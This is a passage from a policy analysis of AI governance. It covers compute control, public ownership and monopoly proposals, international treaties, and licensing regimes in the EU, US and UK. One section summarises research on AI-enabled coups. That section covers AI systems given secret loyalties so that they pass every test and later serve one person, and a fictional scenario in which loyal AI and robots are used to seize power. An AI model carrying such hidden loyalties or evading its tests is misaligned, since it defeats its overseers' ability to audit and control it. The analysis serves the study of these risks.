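The real delay may well be shorter. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, yet in early 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only four months behind. Followers benefit from knowing what works. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and others identify it, reproduce it and close the gap. If control of compute stopped the leader from making the advance, followers would have nothing to copy, and the delay could be longer.

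A few months' delay is useful if, for example, the AI Security Institute tests a model and hospitals and energy companies fix the flaws it finds before attackers have a similar one. Barnett thinks that to hold AI back for longer, governments would probably have to restrict research as well, perhaps by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. That would go much further than counting chips, and it would give up one of the main attractions of compute policy, which is that it controls machines rather than ideas.

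Running many AI agents also takes a lot of hardware. Under the previous section's assumptions, an agent that uses a million tokens an hour needs slightly more than one GPU. A server with eight GPUs could support about seven such agents, but a million agents would need 1.1 million GPUs, most of the capacity of Colossus 2. Ord points out that if longer reasoning means each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

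In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026) in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the model let other companies run it on their own machines, so Moonshot's shortage did not restrict their use of it.

### Which aims this supports

Control of compute is most useful against dangers that depend on scale. Replacing a large workforce with AI, or running a million agents to speed up AI research, takes a cluster that a government can find and switch off. Controlling compute is also a good way to learn who is approaching the frontier, and a reasonable way to delay a competitor by months, perhaps by a year or two.

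Controlling compute is a poor way to prevent all access to a known capability. If a model could help somebody design a pathogen, that person would need only a server to run it, and the number of GPUs needed to train such a model would fall every year. A government worried about this has to concentrate on whether developers release the model, how well they protect its files, and what people can do with its advice. Control of compute could at most delay the first such model, which would give time to prepare those defences.

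Even where the argument for controlling AI through compute is strongest, Britain's control is limited because most of the largest clusters are in the United States. British officials could require reports on large training runs and large groups of agents in British data centres, and the Growth Zones would make those reports more informative. But the officials could not inspect or slow down a training run in Memphis without American help.

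## State ownership and state monopoly of frontier compute

Under reporting rules, officials would learn about large training runs, but companies would keep the chips, the models and the profits. Some politicians and researchers want the state to own part of AI instead. Their proposals range from a minority shareholding to a single laboratory with the sole right to train the most capable models.

| What the state would hold | What it could decide | What private companies could still do |
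|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies | Little, unless the shares carry votes | Everything they do now |
| A public lab with its own machines | What that lab trains and whom it serves | Compete with it |
| Private labs or clusters that it has taken over | Everything inside them | Carry on, if the state has left them alone |
| A monopoly on the largest training runs | Whether anyone trains a new frontier model | Train smaller models and run existing ones |

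### Shares and dividends

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP on the Commons Business and Trade Committee, has made the main British proposal for a financial stake. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), he proposes expanding the Sovereign AI fund into a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. It would take a share of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a company make a profit.

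His first example is electricity. Firms such as Microsoft are being offered grid connections as late as 2033, so a government that can connect a data centre sooner could ask its owner for a stake in return. Britain has at least 500 data centres, and the energy regulator said in July that another 315 projects had applied for connections. Some of those applications are probably speculative or duplicates, but ministers still have considerable bargaining power.

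Byrne is worried about public trust as well as money. In a King's College London poll he cites, 65% thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. He fears that workers who expect to lose out will be slow to adopt AI. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* proposes a similar Citizens' Ownership Fund, and suggests that companies could trade some equity for time on national computing infrastructure. Taxpayers would then get something back if a company that had used AIRR later sold itself to a bigger one.

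The dividends would be tiny for a long time. The existing fund has £500 million and buys stakes of £1 million to £10 million, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). That is about £7 for each person in Britain, and at a 4% return it would pay each of them 29p a year. To pay everyone £100 a year, the fund would need

£100 × 69 million people ÷ 0.04 = £172.5 billion

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much bigger measure, a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). A public fund would hold and vote the shares, take board seats and eventually make direct payments to Americans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders he supported the principle but not the 50% figure, according to Euronews (2026). A few weeks later, Altman reportedly offered about 5% of OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion at the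 company's March valuation (Morin, 2026).

A 5% stake in OpenAI, divided among 340 million Americans, would be worth $125 per person and pay each of them $5 a year at a 4% return. A 50% stake would pay $50 a year. Neither payment would be much help to someone who lost their job. The payments would be far larger if AI companies came to earn a large part of the national income, which is also when people would need them most.

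The bigger difference between the two offers is control. Half the votes would let the government decide how OpenAI uses its compute, while 5% might give it no say. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 10% stake with no votes or board seats, according to *Wind of change*. The shares have since risen almost sixfold, but the stake gives the government no formal power over Intel's factories.

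The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* opens with President Trump's remark about his views and Sanders's that "we have certain things that aren't that far apart". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes government stakes (Ma, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026) thinks the Sanders bill has serious legal problems, but also blames Trump's deals for setting the precedent.

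The best objection is the American Action Forum's warning that a government shareholder would be inclined to protect established companies. A state that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed an OpenAI model or a new competitor took OpenAI's customers. A passive 5% stake would create the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale. An ordinary tax on profits would spread the conflict across the whole industry, but it would raise nothing until companies made a profit.

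### A public AI option

A government could also build its own AI lab and let anyone use the results, leaving private companies free to compete with it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders favour this kind of public AI. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs. They want public models to be open to inspection, trained only on properly licensed data and free of paid brand promotion.

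Training a decent model is within reach of such a lab, since Isambard-AI could train the 200-billion-parameter example in about 96 days. Serving it to the public is harder. At the inference speed assumed earlier, each 1,000-token answer takes a GPU four seconds. If 10 million people each asked for ten answers a day, the lab would need

10,000,000 × 10 × 4 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 4,600 GPUs

running constantly, and two or three times as many at busy hours. That is most of Isambard-AI just to keep up with the average demand, for a model well behind the frontier.

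A public lab is therefore a poor way to take customers from ChatGPT, and it gives the government no say over what OpenAI trains. It makes more sense for a court, a school or a health service that needs to know how its model works and that the supplier won't change it without warning. Those users would accept a weaker model, and they are few enough for a public machine to serve.

### Taking over private labs and clusters

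Schneier and Sanders want to go further if investors lose faith in OpenAI and Anthropic. They think this could happen because new models lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source competitors give similar ones away. Under their plan, the American government would take over the failing companies and split them in two. Research would continue in national laboratories under congressional supervision. The computing side would become something like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would have to accept civil-service pay.

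The plan has a major gap because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. A government that bought both companies would get their researchers, model files and contracts, but companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon would still own the clusters. The government would have to buy those too or keep paying rent. OpenAI's commitments for 2026 alone, about $50 billion, equal a quarter of the $200 billion research budget that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages.

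Pay is another difficulty. Schneier and Sanders are content to let staff leave if they dislike the new salaries, but many of the best would presumably go to Google, which the plan does not cover. The plan's most sensible part is waiting for a crash, since the government could then buy chips and data centres cheaply.

Officials in Washington have mostly discussed controlling AI companies without buying them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "soft nationalization" and predicts that it will come in stages. Companies would first have to report their training runs and submit models for testing. Later they would need the government's agreement to some releases, and then they would do classified work and give the state priority on their hardware. The government would take ownership only if these measures failed, or after a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough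 or a model with alarming new abilities.

The main legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the US president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers. President Biden used it for the reporting rules in his 2023 executive order on AI. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, warned that he could invoke the Act. Under such an order, Anthropic would keep its shares, staff and profits, but the government would decide whom it served first.

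A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as a response to superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning. According to another Fortune article (2026), Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, told other technology executives that political momentum favours nationalisation and that they were too relaxed about it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted two years ago that by 2026 or 2027 the US government would be asking whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AI, and a congressional commission has since recommended one.

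A formal takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution. Even China, which could seize a lab far more easily, prefers to steer its companies through procurement, planning and access to compute. The Cairo Review attributes this to the risk that a nationalised lab would lose its best researchers and fall behind.

### One laboratory with exclusive rights

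A government can nationalise every lab in its own country and still face competition from abroad. Proposals for a monopoly try to deal with this by allowing only one institution, usually an international one, to do the most dangerous work.

The idea reached a wide audience in April 2023, when Hogarth (2023) wrote in the *Financial Times* that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect everyone on Earth, with no democratic oversight. Hogarth, an investor in Anthropic, was partly criticising his own industry. He suggested confining attempts to build "God-like AI" to an "island", a secure facility where researchers would work under supervision. *Why Creating an ‘Island’ for God-Like AI Might Not Be the Best* (2023), a sceptical blog post, stresses that the island is a metaphor. Later that year Hogarth became the first chair of the British taskforce that grew into the AI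 Security Institute, a much milder measure than the island he had proposed.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, turned the idea into an institution. (Miotti now runs Control AI.) Their plan would work as follows:

1. Countries sign a treaty, perhaps with the United States and China in the lead, and any other country may join.
2. Each member orders the cloud companies on its territory to refuse training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A lower threshold triggers audits and closer monitoring.
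3. Only the joint laboratory may go above the limit. It starts with models about as capable as existing ones and tries to make them provably safe.
4. If it succeeds, it moves slowly to more capable models. If it fails, it stops and waits for a breakthrough.
5. Members share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries.
6. Members stop exporting AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to countries that stay out or break the rules.

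The laboratory would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for disclosing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single institution might be slower at safety research than many competing groups, and they allow for a network of fewer than ten labs. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to any of it.

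Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model is safe, so under a "provably safe" standard the laboratory might spend decades without releasing anything more capable than what people already have. Supporters could reasonably reply that this is how it should work, but a country that joined for the medical discoveries might lose patience.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sketches a monopoly that would itself build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international body that ran early communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could buy in later.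 Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MAGIC limit.

Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States, with 52%, could take ordinary decisions by itself. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would have 15% between them, so an equal split would give Britain slightly less than 2%. Britain's real influence would come from joining three other founders to block a major decision, and from access to kill switches. The leaders of every founding country would have access to these switches, which could shut the machines down, and half the data centres would be outside the United States.

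Forethought presents this work as unfinished, and its author has become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

### The agreement to declare and monitor clusters

MIRI proposes a halt, with no joint laboratory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that superintelligence (AI much better than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction, and that researchers may need decades to learn how to build it safely.

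| Limit | Effect |
|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any larger cluster must be in a declared and monitored facility |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any larger training run needs approval in advance |
| 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may train an existing model further by more than this |
| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may train a new model with more than this |
| 120 days | Deadline for countries to find, move and register their clusters |
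| 90 days | Longest gap between updates to the register |
| 14 days | Minimum notice before moving any AI chips |

Governments would first find the chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. They would move the larger clusters into a manageable number of sites that inspectors can reach. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit the code and data for review, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the facility and give written approval. People could keep using existing models.

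The limits fit together quite well, because somebody with a small undeclared cluster would take years to break the main ban. Sixteen H100s running at their full theoretical speed would need about a week for 10^22 operations and about two years for 10^24. At the more realistic speed assumed in earlier sections, 10^24 operations would take five years.

In Britain, the treaty would restrict even fairly small training runs. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, would be a declared site. AIRR's Gateway route for beginners gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and using the whole grant on one run would require approval from an American and a Chinese inspector there. The 8-billion-parameter model described earlier would also need approval, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the 200-billion-parameter model would use 18 times the compute at which the ban begins.

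Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They call the ban regrettable but necessary. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make it easier to check on them.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. The director of the agreement's technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the council approved. The agreement does not require governments to buy the chips, so a cloud company might still own its GPUs but lose control over nearly all decisions about them. Scher and colleagues do suggest that the United States could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation.

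Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for this yet and suggest building up to it in steps, starting with transparency between governments.

### Would a monopoly end the race and make AI accountable?

Supporters of public ownership say it would end a reckless commercial race, put elected governments in charge and share the gains. Ownership could share the gains, but based on the sums above, the amounts would be small unless AI companies become enormously profitable.

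A national monopoly would end the race between companies in that country. Schneier and Sanders add that it would save the electricity and chips that competing labs use on similar models. But it would not end the race with other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government-run American project might speed up the race, since Beijing would see it as a military programme and respond. Concern about racing is therefore a much better argument for an agreement that includes China than for nationalisation.

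Hogarth's complaint about a few unelected executives is fair, but a state laboratory is not automatically more accountable. *Taking control* (2023), which pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute, promises that the consortium would allow "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But MAGIC would be one of the most secret facilities in the world, so voters would not be allowed to know enough to oversee it and would have to rely on a few politicians with security clearance.

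The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is also a problem for supporters of state ownership. The company tried to rule out mass surveillance of citizens, and the government objected to a supplier setting such limits. A state-owned lab could not have refused. The dispute shows the value of having someone outside the government who can refuse, though it doesn't prove that companies are better guardians, since most have strong reasons to please a big customer.

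### The danger of a government with sole control

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest account of what could go wrong. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. The report is about systems that are far more capable than current ones and surpass top human experts at things like strategy, weapons design and hacking.

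It identifies three sources of risk. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Somebody inside an AI project could build in secret loyalty to someone, so that a system passed every test and later acted for the person it secretly served. A handful of people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

A single central project makes all this worse. Its staff would know far more than any outsider about how to hide a secret loyalty in an AI system, so nobody independent could audit its systems properly. Other developers would have no comparable systems that could be used to monitor the project's. With no competitors, the project would have little commercial reason to share its best models. The army and the civil service would depend on the same supplier, so one flaw could affect both.

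In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of an American government project in 2030 gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He has it make each new generation of AI systems loyal to him, including the systems the army uses. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, he surrounds the White House with robots. The scenario is fictional and requires several safeguards to fail in a row, but each step uses authority that the head of such a project might well have.

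MIRI replies that the present course is more dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that between one and ten people might control superintelligence if a company builds it first. Forethought agrees that a chief executive could also stage a coup, but considers the risk significantly higher with only one project. MIRI's argument is a good defence of stopping everyone, but not of a government stopping everyone else while it continues.

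Another reply is to divide control. If a country must have a central project, Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee it. Forethought also says that no single official should have too much power to act alone, that several organisations should be able to sell access to the models, and that the armed forces should buy AI from more than one developer. It prefers a partnership with private companies to outright nationalisation.

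In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it, and he gave them back. But the court had no troops and depended on the president and his officials to obey. If AI systems did the officials' work, a ruling would take effect only if those systems followed it.

AI developers could train systems to obey the law, as Forethought recommends, but disputes about what the law requires are harder to handle. A system that relied on its own interpretation might act on a loophole, and one that always deferred to a court would allow the judges to stage a coup. Legal checks are likely to work best early on, while people still carry out most orders, so a government would need to set them up before the project had much power.

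Allied oversight has the advantage that no single leader can abolish it. The Intelsat-style plan would encrypt the model and give each founder a part of it. This would protect stored copies, but a data centre needs a complete working copy to run the model, and half the data centres would be on American soil. A foreign leader's kill switch would help only if it still worked after American soldiers had seized the data centre.

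Forethought has published conflicting views on a centralised AGI project. *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world, governments rather than companies should lead it, and a coalition of democracies should run it under a temporary arrangement. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses how uncertain this is.

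No real cases exist to settle the matter, but the arguments and scenarios are enough to make a single national project seem unwise unless the alternative is clearly worse. The concern about misuse applies less to the MIRI agreement, under which nobody would have a superhuman system. That agreement could also be abused, however, because it would oblige governments that already watch their citizens closely to watch their scientists too.

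### What Britain could nationalise

Parliament can nationalise a company by passing a law, normally with compensation. We Own It's *How and why Andy Burnham should deliver public ownership* proposes that ministers regulate utilities firmly and take them over through special administration when they fail. The paper is not about AI, but the procedure could suit a bankrupt data-centre operator whose customers include hospitals. The government would keep the machines running and could buy them at a low price.

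A solvent data centre would cost more. The chips in the 5,000-GPU centre in the north of England are worth about £108 million at the hardware price used earlier ($28,000 per H100-equivalent). For that plus the price of the building, Britain would get roughly a second Isambard-AI, which is a reasonable deal. As with requisitioning, it would get the chips but not the American models.

The chips for a full 500-megawatt Growth Zone would cost about £9.9 billion, around ten times the money for expanding AIRR. There is also little at that scale for the state to take over yet. European Business Magazine's *The UK Just Launched a £500m AI Fund* notes that OpenAI paused Stargate UK because of energy costs and regulatory uncertainty. Fear of nationalisation would give other investors another reason to hold back.

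Google DeepMind is the obvious target for anyone who wants Britain to own a frontier developer. Parliament could take over its London business, but Google could cut off the new owner's access to Google's clusters and models the same day. The researchers could also resign, and many would have offers from California within a week, so Britain would have paid for little more than office space.

A British state monopoly on frontier training would be easy to declare but would have almost no effect, because hardly anyone does such training in Britain. Byrne's fund is more realistic, since ministers control planning and have some influence over grid connections. They could ask for guaranteed computing time as well as shares, and the computing time would be more useful to researchers than a small dividend.

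Britain could gain a say over the largest clusters only through a treaty. Forethought's plan makes Britain a founder with a kill switch and a small vote. The MIRI draft gives it no seat on the council unless the United States and China agree to add one, and would open British supercomputers to their inspectors. Britain would therefore have good reason to join the negotiations before the council's membership was decided.

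## Licensing: permission to train or release large models

The MIRI draft would require approval before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. A government could impose the same rule in its own territory without a treaty and without owning any chips. The EU and several American states regulate large models but don't require this kind of approval. The Trump administration says it opposes licensing but seems to have ended up with something close to it.

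### Permission, notice and testing

A developer that needs a licence has to wait for permission, while one that only has a duty to notify can tell the authorities what it is doing and carry on. A government can also require developers to report safety results or accidents, or to let someone test the model. These duties don't amount to a licence if the developer can release the model whatever the results. A power to take a model off the market isn't a licence either, because the developer doesn't have to ask before releasing it.

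A government could require permission to train a large model or to release it. An official deciding whether to allow the training run in the north of England would know how many GPUs the developer had booked, how well it protected its files and how its last model behaved. But nobody could test the new model, because it wouldn't exist yet.

A release licence allows a proper test of the model, but by then the developer may have been using it internally for months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI's agents were working with an unreleased model when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A release licence would not have prevented the break-in.

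### The thresholds in law

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, very roughly 100,000 H100s, also had to tell the government where it was.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. When it notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model shouldn't be classified this way. The deadline is early because developers allocate their compute well in advance and so can tell beforehand that a model will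 cross the threshold, according to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the files and report serious incidents. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). It can now demand documents (European Commission, *Article 91*), evaluate a model itself, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing to hand over information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

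This is strong supervision, but a developer that has met its duties can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval.

California and New York regulate developers of large models without requiring the state to approve a model first. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish safety information when they release a model and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

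OpenAI has proposed that Congress copy these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then bar the states from going further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That would create a national reporting regime and prevent any state from requiring a licence.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Can officials stop a release? | Does it apply to the example run? |
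|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Notify, share test results | No | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission's decision | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents | They can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, if the developer offers the model in the EU |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information, report incidents | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same as California | No | No |
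| US framework, 2026 | Classified tests | None, officially | Not under the framework itself | Nobody outside can tell |
| UK | None | None specific to large models | No dedicated power | No |

The example run uses 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 80% more than the European threshold. Even the lowest multiplier gives 1.5 × 10^25, which is still above it. The 5,000 GPUs would pass the threshold on day 58 of the 104-day run, but the developer would have to notify the Commission much earlier, because it would have known the size of the run when it booked the GPUs. The same GPUs would take 579 days to reach the American threshold.

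The choice of threshold affects which models are covered. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 is above the European threshold and below the American ones, while Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well, is below all of them. Each year it takes less compute to reach the same ability, so more models like Kimi K2.5 will fall below a fixed threshold. According to its questions and answers, the European Commission can partly address this by adding a model to the list based on its test results, number of users or access to tools.

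### The American framework of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials develop classified tests of how well a model can hack and defend computers, rather than setting a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". The developer also helps officials select those partners.

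An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump dropped that draft hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China. Kevin Hassett, one of his economic advisers, had talked of vetting models "just like an FDA drug", which needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, according to the legal website Just Security. Under section 3(c) of the signed order, nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

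Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it to a small group of partners. OpenAI said this process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Also on 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic supply its models to certain partners, and it lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch in early July.

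The White House showed the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk, but does not define either phrase. Open models are exempt. During the review, the developer's own employees would have only limited access to the model. This rule is surprisingly strict for a voluntary scheme, though it addresses some of the risk from unreleased models.

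Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. Conner's full argument is in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets early access and effectively decides when the public can have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but after what happened to Anthropic, other developers know what the government can do if they refuse a request, so their cooperation is voluntary "in name only".

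This argument is persuasive. OpenAI wanted to release a model, waited at officials' request, and released it once they agreed, which is how a licence works. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, reaches the same conclusion. But the evidence comes from only two companies in one summer, and the officials may have had good reasons. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

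The legal basis for a compulsory permit is weak. According to Just Security, the government would need an existing or new statute to require one, and the courts would quickly block any attempt to act without that authority. This protects only companies willing to sue, and a developer with federal contracts may prefer to wait a month rather than take the government to court.

The American system lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable in other industries, such as published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the "worst version" of licensing. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

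Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The proposed FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a smaller improvement, which is to keep the hacking tests secret but publish a compute or capability screen so that developers at least know whether they face a review. This seems an easy change. A compute threshold is a crude measure of danger, but developers don't need a security clearance to check whether a model exceeds it.

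### Licensing through the cloud company

A government can also regulate training through the companies that rent out the chips. In the English example, this would work as follows:

1. The developer asks to book 5,000 GPUs for 104 days.
2. The cloud company checks who the developer is, who owns it and what it plans to do.
3. Because the booking is above a set size, the cloud company reports it to the government.
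4. If the law requires a licence, the cloud company refuses to start until the developer produces one.

With only the first three steps, this is a reporting system. The fourth makes it a licence, and the cloud company enforces it.

The cloud company knows that the booking comes to 12.5 million GPU-hours, so it can work out the largest training run the customer could do. It may not know whether the customer is training a language model or simulating the weather, so it has to ask, and the customer could lie. A developer could also split the work by booking 500 GPUs from each of ten suppliers. Officials would notice only if the reporting threshold was below 500 GPUs and somebody compared the reports. Google and Meta train on their own chips, so no outside supplier can check them, and a government would have to place the duty on them directly.

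Researchers put this idea to the British government in 2023. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had submitted evidence to the Future of Compute review. After the report was published, two GovAI researchers joined colleagues from OpenAI and two other research centres to respond to it. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues complained in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* that the report gave the risks of large-scale AI one short paragraph and no practical recommendations.

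Under the UK proposals, cloud companies would check customers who wanted very large amounts of compute, much as banks check theirs to prevent money laundering. These checks were expected to affect only a handful of customers. AI companies would also report training runs above a very high threshold, perhaps starting with a voluntary pilot, and might later need a licence for them. Researchers who wanted more compute on the public machines would have to show that they would use it responsibly or accept outside scrutiny.

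Britain has built the public supercomputers but has not made the reporting or the customer checks compulsory. AIRR's larger grants get closer scrutiny, though mainly of their scientific merit and value to the country. Ministers could add a safety condition to the grants without legislation, because they are giving the compute away.

The United States went further for a while. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that were training large models with dangerous cyber capabilities. The department could also have restricted or banned particular customers. A British developer renting from an American company would probably have counted as foreign, so the US government might have learned about a training run in the north of England before the British government did. But the provisional threshold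 for a report was again 10^26 FLOP, so the example run would have led only to an identity check.

The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and with it the instruction behind the AI reporting. The identity checks are based on a separate order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so a later administration could revive them more easily than the reporting.

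### The prospects of a British AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government has not introduced a bill, and two parliamentary committees have lost patience with the delay.

The first was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Alex Sobel, the MP behind the shutdown clause. On 14 September 2026, its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new AI law and a single regulator with enforcement powers. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include a duty on developers to look for risks to human rights and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, and that ministers had two months to reply. The committee is mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so a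 bill written to satisfy it might not contain a compute threshold.

In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, came closer to the subject of licensing with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British law. Three of those gaps are that the AI Security Institute has no legal right to see a model before release, developers don't have to produce evidence that a model is safe, and nobody has the power to halt its deployment. If Parliament closed these three, Britain would have most of what it needs for a release licence. Parliament could still let developers go ahead unless officials objected, which would be faster and need fewer staff than approving every release.

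Ministers are not keen on requiring licences for large models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said this autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer can train on material that it owns or has licensed. If it uses anything else, the owners can sue, but that is very different from a ban. Copyright law also doesn't address whether a model is dangerous.

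Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter. A bill looks unlikely in the next few months because the G20 presidency is still ahead. The government's October clause on inspecting and testing AI suppliers may be the only new law for some time.

### Licences and public machines compared

Licensing is far cheaper for the state than public compute. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each costs £150,000 a year, including overheads, the unit costs £5.4 million a year, while Isambard-AI cost £225 million. That is probably too few people to examine every important model, and a licensing office would need more because developers could not proceed until it replied. But at the same rate, even 500 staff would cost only £75 million a year.

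Developers would bear much of the real cost. Suppose the developer in the example has already reserved its GPUs when officials ask for 30 days to decide. At £2 per GPU-hour, the idle machines would cost

5,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days × £2 = £7.2 million

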